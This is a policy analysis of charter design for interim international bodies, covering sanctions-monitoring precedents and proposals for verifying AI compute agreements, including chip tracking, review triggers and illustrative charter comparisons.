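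The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) has reported on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cyber operations and its workers abroad. It has published three reports in two years, a slightly faster rate than the UN panel's 20 in 15 years, although each covers a single subject. The second report drew on intelligence from private companies as well as governments and was one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activity, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

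The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), shows what the team can find out and the limits of its knowledge. It estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The upper figure is almost three times the lower one. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the team, which gets its information from the participating governments and open sources.

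The team tried to make up for its narrow membership by notifying 35 countries before publication and giving them a chance to respond. It included replies that contained new information or described action the countries had taken. This procedure is useful for any body without formal powers, because a government is more likely to correct an error if it learns of the error before newspapers report it.

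Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its scrutiny unlawful interference. That reaction is weak evidence of lost authority, because North Korea would hardly have welcomed the same findings from the UN. Whether governments outside the team act on its work is a better test. In October 2026, 11 countries and the EU cited its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). But the United States, Australia and four EU members participate in the team, so these sanctions do not show that it has persuaded anyone new.

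The team has one clear advantage over the UN panel, which is that Russia cannot close it. Even so, its participants seem to regard it as second best. In a statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), they urged the Security Council to restore the panel at its former strength.

Supporters cannot always count on building a replacement. The Council's committee for the restored sanctions on Iran had neither a chair nor an expert panel in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A replacement needs either a willing organisation with the right expertise or a group of governments with good intelligence and a reason to share it.

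### Stopping at once or closing in stages

UNMOVIC's mandate ended immediately, but closing the body took another eight months. The Council had not planned for this period, so a small staff on short contracts started sorting the archive before its members had decided who could read it.

Drafters could instead provide a funded closing period of, say, 12 months that begins automatically when the mandate ends. Staff would catalogue the records, store samples under seal, dispose of dangerous material and keep the list of experts up to date, but they would have no power to inspect, interview new witnesses or publish findings. If a successor body were set up during this period, staff would hand everything over to it and the period would end early.

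This would also make a blocked renewal less useful to a government that wants to suppress an investigation. The veto would still stop the work, but the evidence would survive in a form another body could use. Syria's investigators had hours between the last failed vote and the end of their mandate, too little time to organize an archive.

Supporters could use the closing period to keep the body running while they wait for a more favorable vote. A government that agreed to the body only because it had an end date would have reason to feel cheated. The list of closing tasks should therefore be exhaustive, and the period should end on a fixed date that members cannot extend. The hardest decision is whether the list should include completing half-finished reports. This would save work that members had paid for, but it would also let the staff accuse a government after their authority to do so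 had lapsed. Passing the evidence to a named custodian is safer, though it may delay a finding by years, as it did in Syria.

The cost need not be large. If all 14 of UNMOVIC's remaining staff had stayed for the full eight months, their time would have equalled about 16 per cent of what its 60 headquarters employees worked in a normal year. Storage, security and the disposal of equipment would cost extra. Members should pay this reserve into a separate account at the start, because a government that has just voted to close a body is unlikely to want to pay more for it. A body with a one-year term would have to collect the whole reserve with its first year's contributions.

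## The case for open-ended technical preparation for AI

A body preparing to verify an agreement on AI would start with much less technical groundwork than the test-ban commission had in 1996. By then seismologists had spent 20 years working out how countries could jointly detect a nuclear explosion. Most of the tools for checking how a rival government uses its computers are still designs or prototypes. Supporters of open-ended preparation want the technical work to begin now, without an end date, because nobody knows how long it will take or when governments will want the results.

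### What inspectors would need

Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring these chips because they are physical objects, unlike the data and algorithms that also go into an AI system. The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a Californian research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, says inspectors would have to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do.

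Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, though small ones would be much easier to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts before cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a site that size needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could also compare manufacturers' sales records with the clusters that owners have declared.

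Checking what the chips do is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log the chips' activity, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. To cheat, a government would have to defeat all the methods in use.

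Such a check might use the power meters. The operator declares every job the data centre has run. Inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then compare the total computing required for all the declared jobs with the total implied by the power readings. If the readings imply 100 units of computing and the declared jobs required only 85, the operator has to account for the other 15.

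No government would let a rival's inspectors read its code or copy its AI models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to check AI work without such access. Hardware in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment for each job. This digital fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The operator later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

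Inspectors also need to keep some of their tests secret. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

### How long the tools would take

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computing done in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought even five years would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons. An earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), estimates separate lead times for changing existing hardware and for replacing it.

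| Method | Readiness or lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
| Privacy features in current commercial chips | Usable now, but a major state might break them | Harack |
| Secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures added to existing hardware | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security, in general use | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
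| Verified rules on data-centre computing | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The methods that are ready first are hard to rely on. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research progresses substantially.

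Commercial tools are further along for less sensitive work. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a system that let each party inspect the code and run it on the others' private data without seeing those data. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but doubts it would protect state secrets from a capable adversary.

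All these figures are the judgements of researchers who favour verification. Baker and colleagues found that the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. The related grants they identified came to at most $14.1 million over two years, about what the test-ban commission spends in five weeks. In April 2026 Harack still put a robust system a few years away, much as he and his colleagues had the previous summer. Because these estimates are measured from the start of serious work, they can stay the same for a long time if nobody funds that work.

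AI may speed up some of the technical preparation. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually carry out audits and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. Such software might be ready sooner than the estimates assume, but factories would still have to make the new devices and technicians would have to install them.

### Twenty years of seismology

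The best precedent for starting without an end date is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on seismic monitoring from 1976 to 1996. Governments had failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone could verify it. Sweden proposed that experts study the technical side in the meantime, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the group on 22 July 1976. The experts were to specify what an international monitoring system should look like, and governments would decide for themselves whether it was good enough to support a treaty.

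The group produced reports by consensus in 1978 and 1979. By 1984, 30 countries had appointed experts to it, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament. It had no fixed end date, but its mandate changed. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) describes the group's 32nd session as the 24th under a new mandate, so the first mandate covered only eight sessions.

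The experts tested their ideas in three large trials, which *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists as milestones in its timeline. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when vibrations reached their stations. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings and tried out experimental data centres. The third, which *GSETT 3* (Ringdal, 1994) described before it began, tested a complete monitoring system. It went into full operation on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the test-ban treaty.

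The group delivered its report on the third trial in August 1996, and the test-ban commission started work that November. It inherited a tested design for its seismic network, a prototype data centre and a community of seismologists who had worked together for years. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies and gave the group much of the credit. He was not a neutral judge, since he was the group's scientific secretary, but no comparable group had worked on the other three technologies.

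That head start did not last in every respect. By 2024 the stations that detect low-frequency sound were delivering a larger share of their data than the auxiliary seismic stations were. Differences in who maintains the stations may explain some of this gap. Still, the other technologies caught up once the commission had a budget, so the 20 years of preparation were helpful but probably not essential.

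#### Open duration or a narrow task

The group took eight years to hold its first trial, and treaty negotiations began more than nine years after that. A five-year limit would have closed it before it had tested anything.

The group's narrow task is a better explanation than its long duration for why governments let it continue. The same conference had a separate committee on a test ban, which did not meet for several years in the 1980s because members could not agree on its mandate, but the experts kept meeting throughout. A government could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding that a ban was desirable, and it gave up little by doing so because the group had no inspectors or stations of its own. The group's long duration helps explain why its work was ready when negotiators wanted it.

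The group also had deadlines. Each trial had a start and an end, needed dozens of stations to send data on time, and finished with a report on what had gone wrong. If the data had not arrived, the experts could not have claimed progress for long.

An AI group would find it harder to stay out of politics than the seismologists did. They could practise on earthquakes, which are frequent and not secret, whereas even a list of a country's AI chips is sensitive. The AI group could begin with clusters that companies volunteer, as Baker and colleagues suggest for pilot programmes. It would also have to work faster, because chip designs, unlike the way vibrations travel through rock, change between one trial and the next.

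### Arguments for leaving the date open

Nobody can say when governments will agree to limit AI. People usually take this to mean that an agreement may come late, but it could also come suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to fairly quick cooperation, sometimes between rivals. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might want inspections within months and find that the hardware needed for them would not be ready for years. An open-ended programme would be useful whether an agreement came late or suddenly.

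Critics can reply that permanent preparation may become a substitute for agreement. A government that pays for verification research can say it is acting on AI risk while accepting no limits. The seismology group began as a fallback when governments could not conclude a treaty. But there is no good evidence that it delayed the treaty, since the nuclear powers had their own reasons to keep testing. The danger seems greater when the preparatory body already provides what the agreement is supposed to, as the test-ban commission does with its data. A group that tested methods but gave governments no live information about each other's chips would leave them with a reason to sign.

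The need to retain skilled staff is also a strong argument for open-ended preparation. AI verification mostly needs specialists in computer security, and several interviewed by Baker and colleagues said the problem differed from their usual work. A company normally trusts at least some of its suppliers, but an inspector has to allow for the possibility that the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user are all working together on a government's orders. If their programme closed, specialists who had learned to work this way would easily find other jobs, and a new body would have to train replacements.

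Keeping the specialists employed has a drawback besides the cost of their salaries. Without an agreement, they would have time for other work, and plenty would be available. Harack expects the same tools to help companies prove to customers that they delete private data or that a model meets a quality standard. Such work would keep the specialists in practice and might pay for some of the research, but it would also give the body clients who wanted it to continue whether or not governments ever reached an agreement. The seismology group avoided this problem because its members worked for national institutes and came to Geneva for meetings. Specialists can maintain their skills in laboratories and universities, so the need to preserve those skills is a stronger argument for continuous funding than for a permanent organisation.

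Supporters of open duration also point out that verification methods need constant revision because chip designs change and researchers find new ways to fool sensors. Baker and colleagues recommend development, then pilot programmes, then attacks by expert teams, all before anyone manufactures the equipment. A programme with two years left might skip the attacks so that it can show results before it ends.

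Critics are right that an organisation without a deadline can postpone revision indefinitely, as the test-ban commission has done with some of its aging equipment. An AI verification body could become very good at inspecting chips that developers no longer use. However, a deadline for the body's methods would prevent this. Members could require a public trial against current hardware every year without threatening to close the body each time.

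### How fast progress affects both sides

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year as developers find more efficient methods. They propose monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At that rate, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep catching systems of the same capability.

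Inspectors who began by watching data centres would therefore have to watch individual chips by the third year if the trend continued. The trend is an average, and a single discovery can bring faster progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate in the same research. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

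This is a good reason to review thresholds often. If a body reviewed them every five years, they would be out of date by a factor of 243 at the end of each period.

Rapid progress is also a reason to avoid gaps like the 13 months between the North Korea panel's closure and its replacement's first report, or the 29 months in the Syrian case. If the threefold change each year continued, an AI body's thresholds would be wrong by a factor of 3.3 after the shorter gap and 14 after the longer one. Rapid progress therefore weakens the case both for an unreviewed mandate and for letting a body lapse while members argue about its successor.

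### A draft agreement without an end date

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed draft of an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, by which they mean AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee the body by consensus.

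The agreement has unlimited duration. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but in that year it must surrender or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it appeared to be developing superintelligence after leaving, it could still face what the draft calls "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes. By comparison, a country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. Withdrawal is meant to be difficult because one departure could restart the race.

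The rules on thresholds are much more flexible. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This allows a quick response while limiting officials' power, but it means the weaker rule returns by default. If American inspectors found that Chinese developers could evade a limit, China could make an emergency change lapse by withholding its approval, and the United States could do the same if the roles were reversed.

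A review conference would meet three years after the agreement took effect and every three years after that. It would assess how the agreement was working, but the draft does not require it to decide anything, and only the Council can adopt amendments. If the computing needed for a dangerous system keeps falling threefold each year, it could fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. The proposal acknowledges that three years may be too long. It also relies on regular tests by the technical body to show when thresholds need to change, and on the research ban to slow the trend.

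#### The staged start

One proposed path to the agreement has several stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems, and later test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would come only after these tests.

These stages have no dates, and no organisation is responsible for the research. Yet the agreement gives countries just 120 days from entry into force to find their large clusters and move them to declared sites. At first, inspectors with physical access would do much of the checking, which reduces the dependence on new hardware, but somebody would have to recruit and train them and agree on their methods beforehand. The draft needs something like the seismology group or a preparatory commission, but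 its staged plan does not provide for one.

In the conference proceedings version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement.

#### The missing exit plan

Some critics who would prefer to continue AI development slowly, under international supervision, object that the draft has no exit plan. They also fear that the research ban would slow the safety work needed to end the halt. Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules and could permit more development once researchers had made a convincing case that it was safe. They think it is too early to write the criteria for doing so, because later officials will know more.

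The paper suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a safety research field with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The authors raise these as possibilities in their explanation, but the duration clause does not mention them.

The defenders are right that a fixed date would make little sense, since nobody knows when the safety problems will be solved. Their reply on who decides is less convincing, because either Council member could keep the halt in place indefinitely by withholding consent, even if every scientist involved thought the conditions had been met. The test-ban commission is waiting for nine ratifications, which anyone can count. Ending a halt on AI would require two governments to agree that a technical problem had been solved, which would be easier to dispute.

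### Existing bodies and a one-year deadline

Governments have begun to create international AI bodies, but none of these bodies has the job of preparing inspections. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, but the panel does not end when their terms do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That evidence could help members of a future verification body review its thresholds, but the panel assesses research, which is different from checking what a government's data centres are doing.

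Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and the safe development of AI, and mentions no end date, review or inspection role. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

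The World AI Cooperation Organization's membership would be an obstacle to verification. Its founders include China, Russia and Brazil, and analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States and China had presented rival approaches to AI governance at a UN meeting the week before. An inspectorate needs the trust of the governments it inspects, and the two most important, the United States and China, would probably have to create it together.

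On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had warned that isolated voluntary pauses would not work if nobody could verify them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

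His deadline resembles INTELSAT's deadline for proposals, but it lacks the duties that made governments act on that one. No committee has to report by November 2027, and no government has to call a conference. If governments meet the date, they will probably have a framework before they have the tools to verify strict rules on data centres. They could limit the first version to rules they can already check, or adopt stricter ones that take effect when the tools are ready. The second option would create another end event that might never come, because a government that disliked the rules could postpone them by underfunding research on the tools.

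## A worked comparison of charters for an interim AI body

The four charters compared here are illustrative, and no government has proposed any of them. Each sets up the same imaginary body to prepare inspections for a treaty limiting the computing used to train AI. The body also checks data centres provisionally until the treaty takes effect. The body has 60 member states, and five of them, including the United States and China, have a veto under any charter that allows one.

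- Charter A: the body lasts until the treaty's parties finish their first conference.
- Charter B: the body has one-year terms. Each renewal needs a simple majority and no veto.
- Charter C: the body has a five-year term, which members can renew once by a two-thirds vote.
- Charter D: the body continues unless two-thirds of members vote to end it. Every two years they must vote on whether to keep, change or end it. Its task list is closed, and a simple majority can change the list at a review.

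If all 60 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 40 votes and a simple majority is 31. Under Charters A and C, members can change the body's tasks at any time by a two-thirds vote, but they never have to discuss them. Under Charter B, they can change the tasks when they renew the mandate. All four charters provide the same funded closing period.

| Situation | Charter | Who must act | If nobody acts | What is lost |
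|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect in three years | A | The parties, by holding their conference | The body waits for the conference | Little, if the hand-over is ready |
| | B | 31 members with no veto, every year | It closes after one year | Most of the preparation |
| | C | Members who want to avoid an overlap | It runs beside the permanent body for about two years | The cost of running both |
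| | D | 40 members, to close it | It runs beside the permanent body indefinitely | The same cost, with no limit |
| Ratification stalls for 15 years | A | Nobody | It continues | Any set occasion to reconsider |
| | B | 31 members with no veto, 14 times | It closes at the next anniversary | Staff and working tools |
| | C | 40 members, in year five | It closes after five years | At least the last five years of checks |
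| | D | All members, at seven reviews | It continues | Money, if reviews become routine |
| A powerful member dislikes a finding | A | Nobody, to keep it open | It continues | Perhaps that member's money and cooperation |
| | B | 31 members with no veto, within a year | It closes | The investigation |
| | C | 40 members, by the end of the first term | It closes when the term ends | The investigation, if 21 members refuse renewal |
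| | D | Nobody, to keep it open | It continues | Perhaps that member's money and cooperation |
| The original checks stop working | A | 40 members, to change the tasks | It keeps running useless checks | Money and well-founded confidence |
| | B | 31 members with no veto, within a year | It closes | The whole body, including staff who could have adapted |
| | C | 40 members, to change the tasks | It runs useless checks until the term ends | Up to five years of reliable checks per term |
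| | D | 31 members, at the next review | It runs useless checks and cannot replace them | Two years of reliable checks, or more if members deadlock |

### Where each charter fails

Charter A works best if the treaty takes effect quickly, because it is the only one that closes the interim body when the permanent one takes over. Under Charter D, 21 members, perhaps including the host country, could keep the interim body open alongside its successor. Drafters can avoid this by adding A's end event to any other charter.

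If ratification stalls for 15 years, Charter C closes the body five years too early even if members renew it. The closest precedent is New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it a month before it was due to expire (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. A capped extension gives governments a deadline for deciding what comes next, but it doesn't ensure that they will agree.

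Under Charter A, a member that dislikes a finding cannot end inspections through its decision on ratification. If its ratification is needed, refusing keeps the interim body open, and ratifying would replace the interim inspectors with permanent ones. The member can still withhold money, as the United States did from the test-ban commission. Under Charter D, it could also claim that the finding fell outside the closed task list, so the list needs to state explicitly that the body may report suspected violations.

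The last situation is the most likely of the four in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways developers can get around limits on training. They can let a finished model use more computing for each answer, or build a cheaper model from an existing one. They can also train a model further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing. Inspectors who look only for very large training runs would miss all of this.

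Charter B gives members the earliest chance to respond, but any of the five veto holders could refuse the new checks, and the body would close if members could not agree on a text. Charter D needs only a simple majority, but its closed list stops staff from adopting a better method between reviews. The list could allow staff to test new methods at data centres whose owners agree, while members would still decide whether to use those methods for inspections.

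Another problem with D's simple majority is that 31 states with hardly any AI chips could impose new inspections on the country whose companies own most of them. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ownership data are incomplete. The United States would be unlikely to join on those terms. Drafters could give the main chip-owning states a veto over new tasks but not over the body's existence.

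The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a stricter default for when checks stop working. If its technical body judges that it can no longer verify how chips are used, their owners must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This gives the owners a strong reason to help develop better checks. However, the United States and China could each use its veto to protect its own data centres. An interim body would also struggle to get this power before the treaty was in force.

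### Charters B and C in numbers

Suppose the body needs five years to develop the tools, as Harack and colleagues estimated, and three more to test them and train inspectors. Charter B then needs seven renewals to last the full eight years. If each renewal has a 98 per cent chance of passing, and the votes are independent, the chance that the body lasts long enough is 0.98^7, or about 87 per cent.

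Charter C needs one renewal, but members may hesitate more over a five-year commitment. If each of the 60 members independently has a 71 per cent chance of voting for renewal, the chance of getting at least 40 votes is about 81 per cent, so B does slightly better than C.

The order reverses if one veto holder is certain to object. B's chance of renewal falls to zero, so the body closes after its first year. C still lasts five years, and its chance of renewal falls only to about 76 per cent, because it now needs 40 votes from the other 59 members.

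| Certain objectors | Chance of lasting eight years under B | Chance under C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 81% |
| One veto holder | 0% | 76% |
| One veto holder and four allies | 0% | 45% |
| One veto holder and nine allies | 0% | 10% |

A two-thirds rule therefore protects the body much better against a lone objector than against one with allies. The members would not decide independently, because a powerful state can offer trade or aid in return for votes. C's main advantage over B is that the objector has to find allies and cannot use their votes until the fifth year.

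An inspected company might also postpone suspicious work until C's end date. Finke warns of a similar problem with limits on AI. Developers who expect the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing to expand, and the date would give interest groups a moment to lobby governments. Such planning is less of a danger under D, which sets no date on which inspections will end.

#### A published proposal similar to C

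Finke nevertheless recommends something close to Charter C. The proposed agreement would end after five years. In the meantime a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely loosen the limits on AI. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The proposal supports a fixed term for a body with a definite task, but its time limit also covers the restrictions on AI. If governments disagreed, both the body and the restrictions could lapse. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt of about five years could greatly reduce the risk but still be too short. Drafters could keep Finke's deadline for the conditions and let the inspectors continue while governments argued about those conditions.

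Finke also lets a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its interests. The period is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, about four months. A right to leave might make D easier to accept, since an unhappy member could go without closing the body for everyone else. That would work for most of the 60 members, but if the United States or China left, the others would have little reason to carry on.

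### A trigger for computing that inspectors cannot see

If reviews happen every two years and the checks fail soon after one, the next may come too late. Members could add a trigger for an early review, based on the share of AI computing capacity that inspectors cannot account for. The sample below measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

> 1. Every six months, the Measurement Panel shall estimate the total capacity of the world's AI chips and the unseen capacity, meaning the capacity of chips whose location and use the body has not verified in the past six months.
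> 2. The chair shall convene the members within 30 days if two consecutive estimates put unseen capacity above 10 per cent of the total or above 500,000 H100-equivalents.
> 3. Within 60 days of that meeting, the members shall vote on whether to keep, change or replace the checks, and on whether this measure still serves its purpose.
> 4. If no option wins enough votes, the existing checks shall continue and the members shall vote again six months later.
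> 5. Any capacity that a member refuses to declare shall count as unseen.

The numbers are placeholders, but existing estimates give an idea of scale. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 22 per cent untraced. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than verifying what it does, so the trigger would go off immediately if it applied from the first day. It should apply only once members have declared their chips and inspectors have visited the main sites.

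The clause has two limits because a percentage can be misleading when the total is growing. A million hidden chips would be 5 per cent of 20 million but only 2.5 per cent of 40 million. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. A fixed number goes out of date as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing, so paragraph 3 requires members to reconsider the measure itself.

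#### Who would measure it

Someone other than the inspectors should calculate the figure that decides whether the inspectors' methods need replacing. A separate panel could compare three sources: production records from chip factories, the body's register of declared chips, and outside estimates. Factory records are useful because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors and three companies make the special memory they need. The panel would need its own budget. UN General Assembly resolution 80/251 encourages governments to set aside resources for reviews, but it would not bind a body outside the UN.

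Epoch AI already does some of this work without any right to inspect. It finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their capacity from permits and company disclosures, as its *Methodology* explains. By September 2026 its public database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing, according to *AI data centers*. A panel with access to factory records and declarations should be able to do better, at least in the member states.

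#### How members and companies could game it

The result depends partly on how widely the panel searches. In November 2025, the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's new database held about 15 per cent of global AI computing (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). That share rose to 44 per cent in ten months, largely because Epoch AI added sites to the database, so the rise does not show that companies had become more open. A government that wanted to avoid a review could pay for a wider search to lower the unseen share. To prevent this, the panel should publish each new estimate alongside one that uses the previous method.

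Companies could also divide their chips among small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its test data and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size.

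More efficient chips will make data centres easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that now takes 10 megawatts would take about 2.4 in three years, well below what satellites can reliably detect. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, and the sample clause counts chips for the same reason. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes could still be effective even if developers spread their work over small clusters.

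A developer could also avoid the trigger by using chips that fall outside the definition of an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, but warn that new training methods could make them more useful to someone trying to evade an agreement. If the panel also left them out, a developer could move work onto them without increasing the official figure.

Paragraph 5 can be abused in the opposite direction, because a government with many chips could force a review whenever it liked by refusing to declare them. Under Charter D this would mostly waste time, since deadlock leaves the inspections in place. The abuse would be much more dangerous if deadlock ended the inspections, so drafters should not combine this trigger with that default.

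The trigger's biggest weakness is that it measures chips, while the danger may come from a new way of using them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes computing thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that may be dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that some research, such as work on training a model across many separate sites, could undermine verification, and that governments may want to ban that research. An interim body could not count on such a ban, but it could hold a yearly test in which outside experts try to hide a forbidden training run at a volunteered data centre. If inspectors missed the run, members would have to meet even if every chip was accounted for.

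A measured trigger would be new to arms control. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who should run an AI control system and what should trigger a response to a violation.

#### Research on moving thresholds

Published work on AI regulation mostly supports regular adjustment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends that policymakers be able to update thresholds and replace the measure they are based on. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that the number of public models trained with more than 10^25 operations will grow from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If that forecast holds and the threshold stays at 10^25, a body that checks every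 model above it will need far more staff.

They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the inspectors' workload steady, but dangerous models could drop out of inspection as the threshold rose. A model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after competitors have trained models a hundred times larger. A moving threshold is therefore more useful for planning staff numbers than for deciding which models are safe.

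*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from the Basel III rules for banks, argues that companies find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. The argument is plausible, but governments also need to know what they have agreed to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the European Commission, which can update the EU's thresholds without full parliamentary approval. An interim body has much less authority than the Commission. Its officials could propose a new threshold at any time, but members should have to vote on it by a set date.

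Charter D's two-year review interval is shorter than the General Assembly's three to five years, but it still looks long for AI. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a threshold set at one review would be nine times too high by the next, so D also needs the trigger.

### Separating research from inspection

The choice between the charters becomes easier if members split the body in two. A research office could have a 12-year term, with a review every two years, and members could close it early by a two-thirds vote. It would develop tools and test them only at sites whose owners volunteered. A separate inspectorate would visit declared sites and report suspected violations. Its powers would lapse every two years unless two-thirds of members renewed them.

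Short terms would still be risky for the inspectors, who would need three renewals to work for eight years. With the 71 per cent support assumed for Charter C, and independent votes, they would have about a 54 per cent chance of winning all three, or 43 per cent if one member was certain to object.

But losing the inspectorate would do much less damage than losing a single combined body. The research office would keep the tools, and the charter could make it custodian of the inspectors' sealed files. If members later agreed to restart inspections, they would not first have to rebuild laboratories or recruit computer security experts.

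The split helps most when ratification stalls. Members could save money by letting inspections lapse for a few years while the research continued, which would be difficult under a single body's charter. The split also helps when AI methods change, because the researchers' main job would be to find out when the checks no longer worked. If the treaty took effect in three years, both parts would move into the permanent organisation, and the inspectors would have needed only one renewal.

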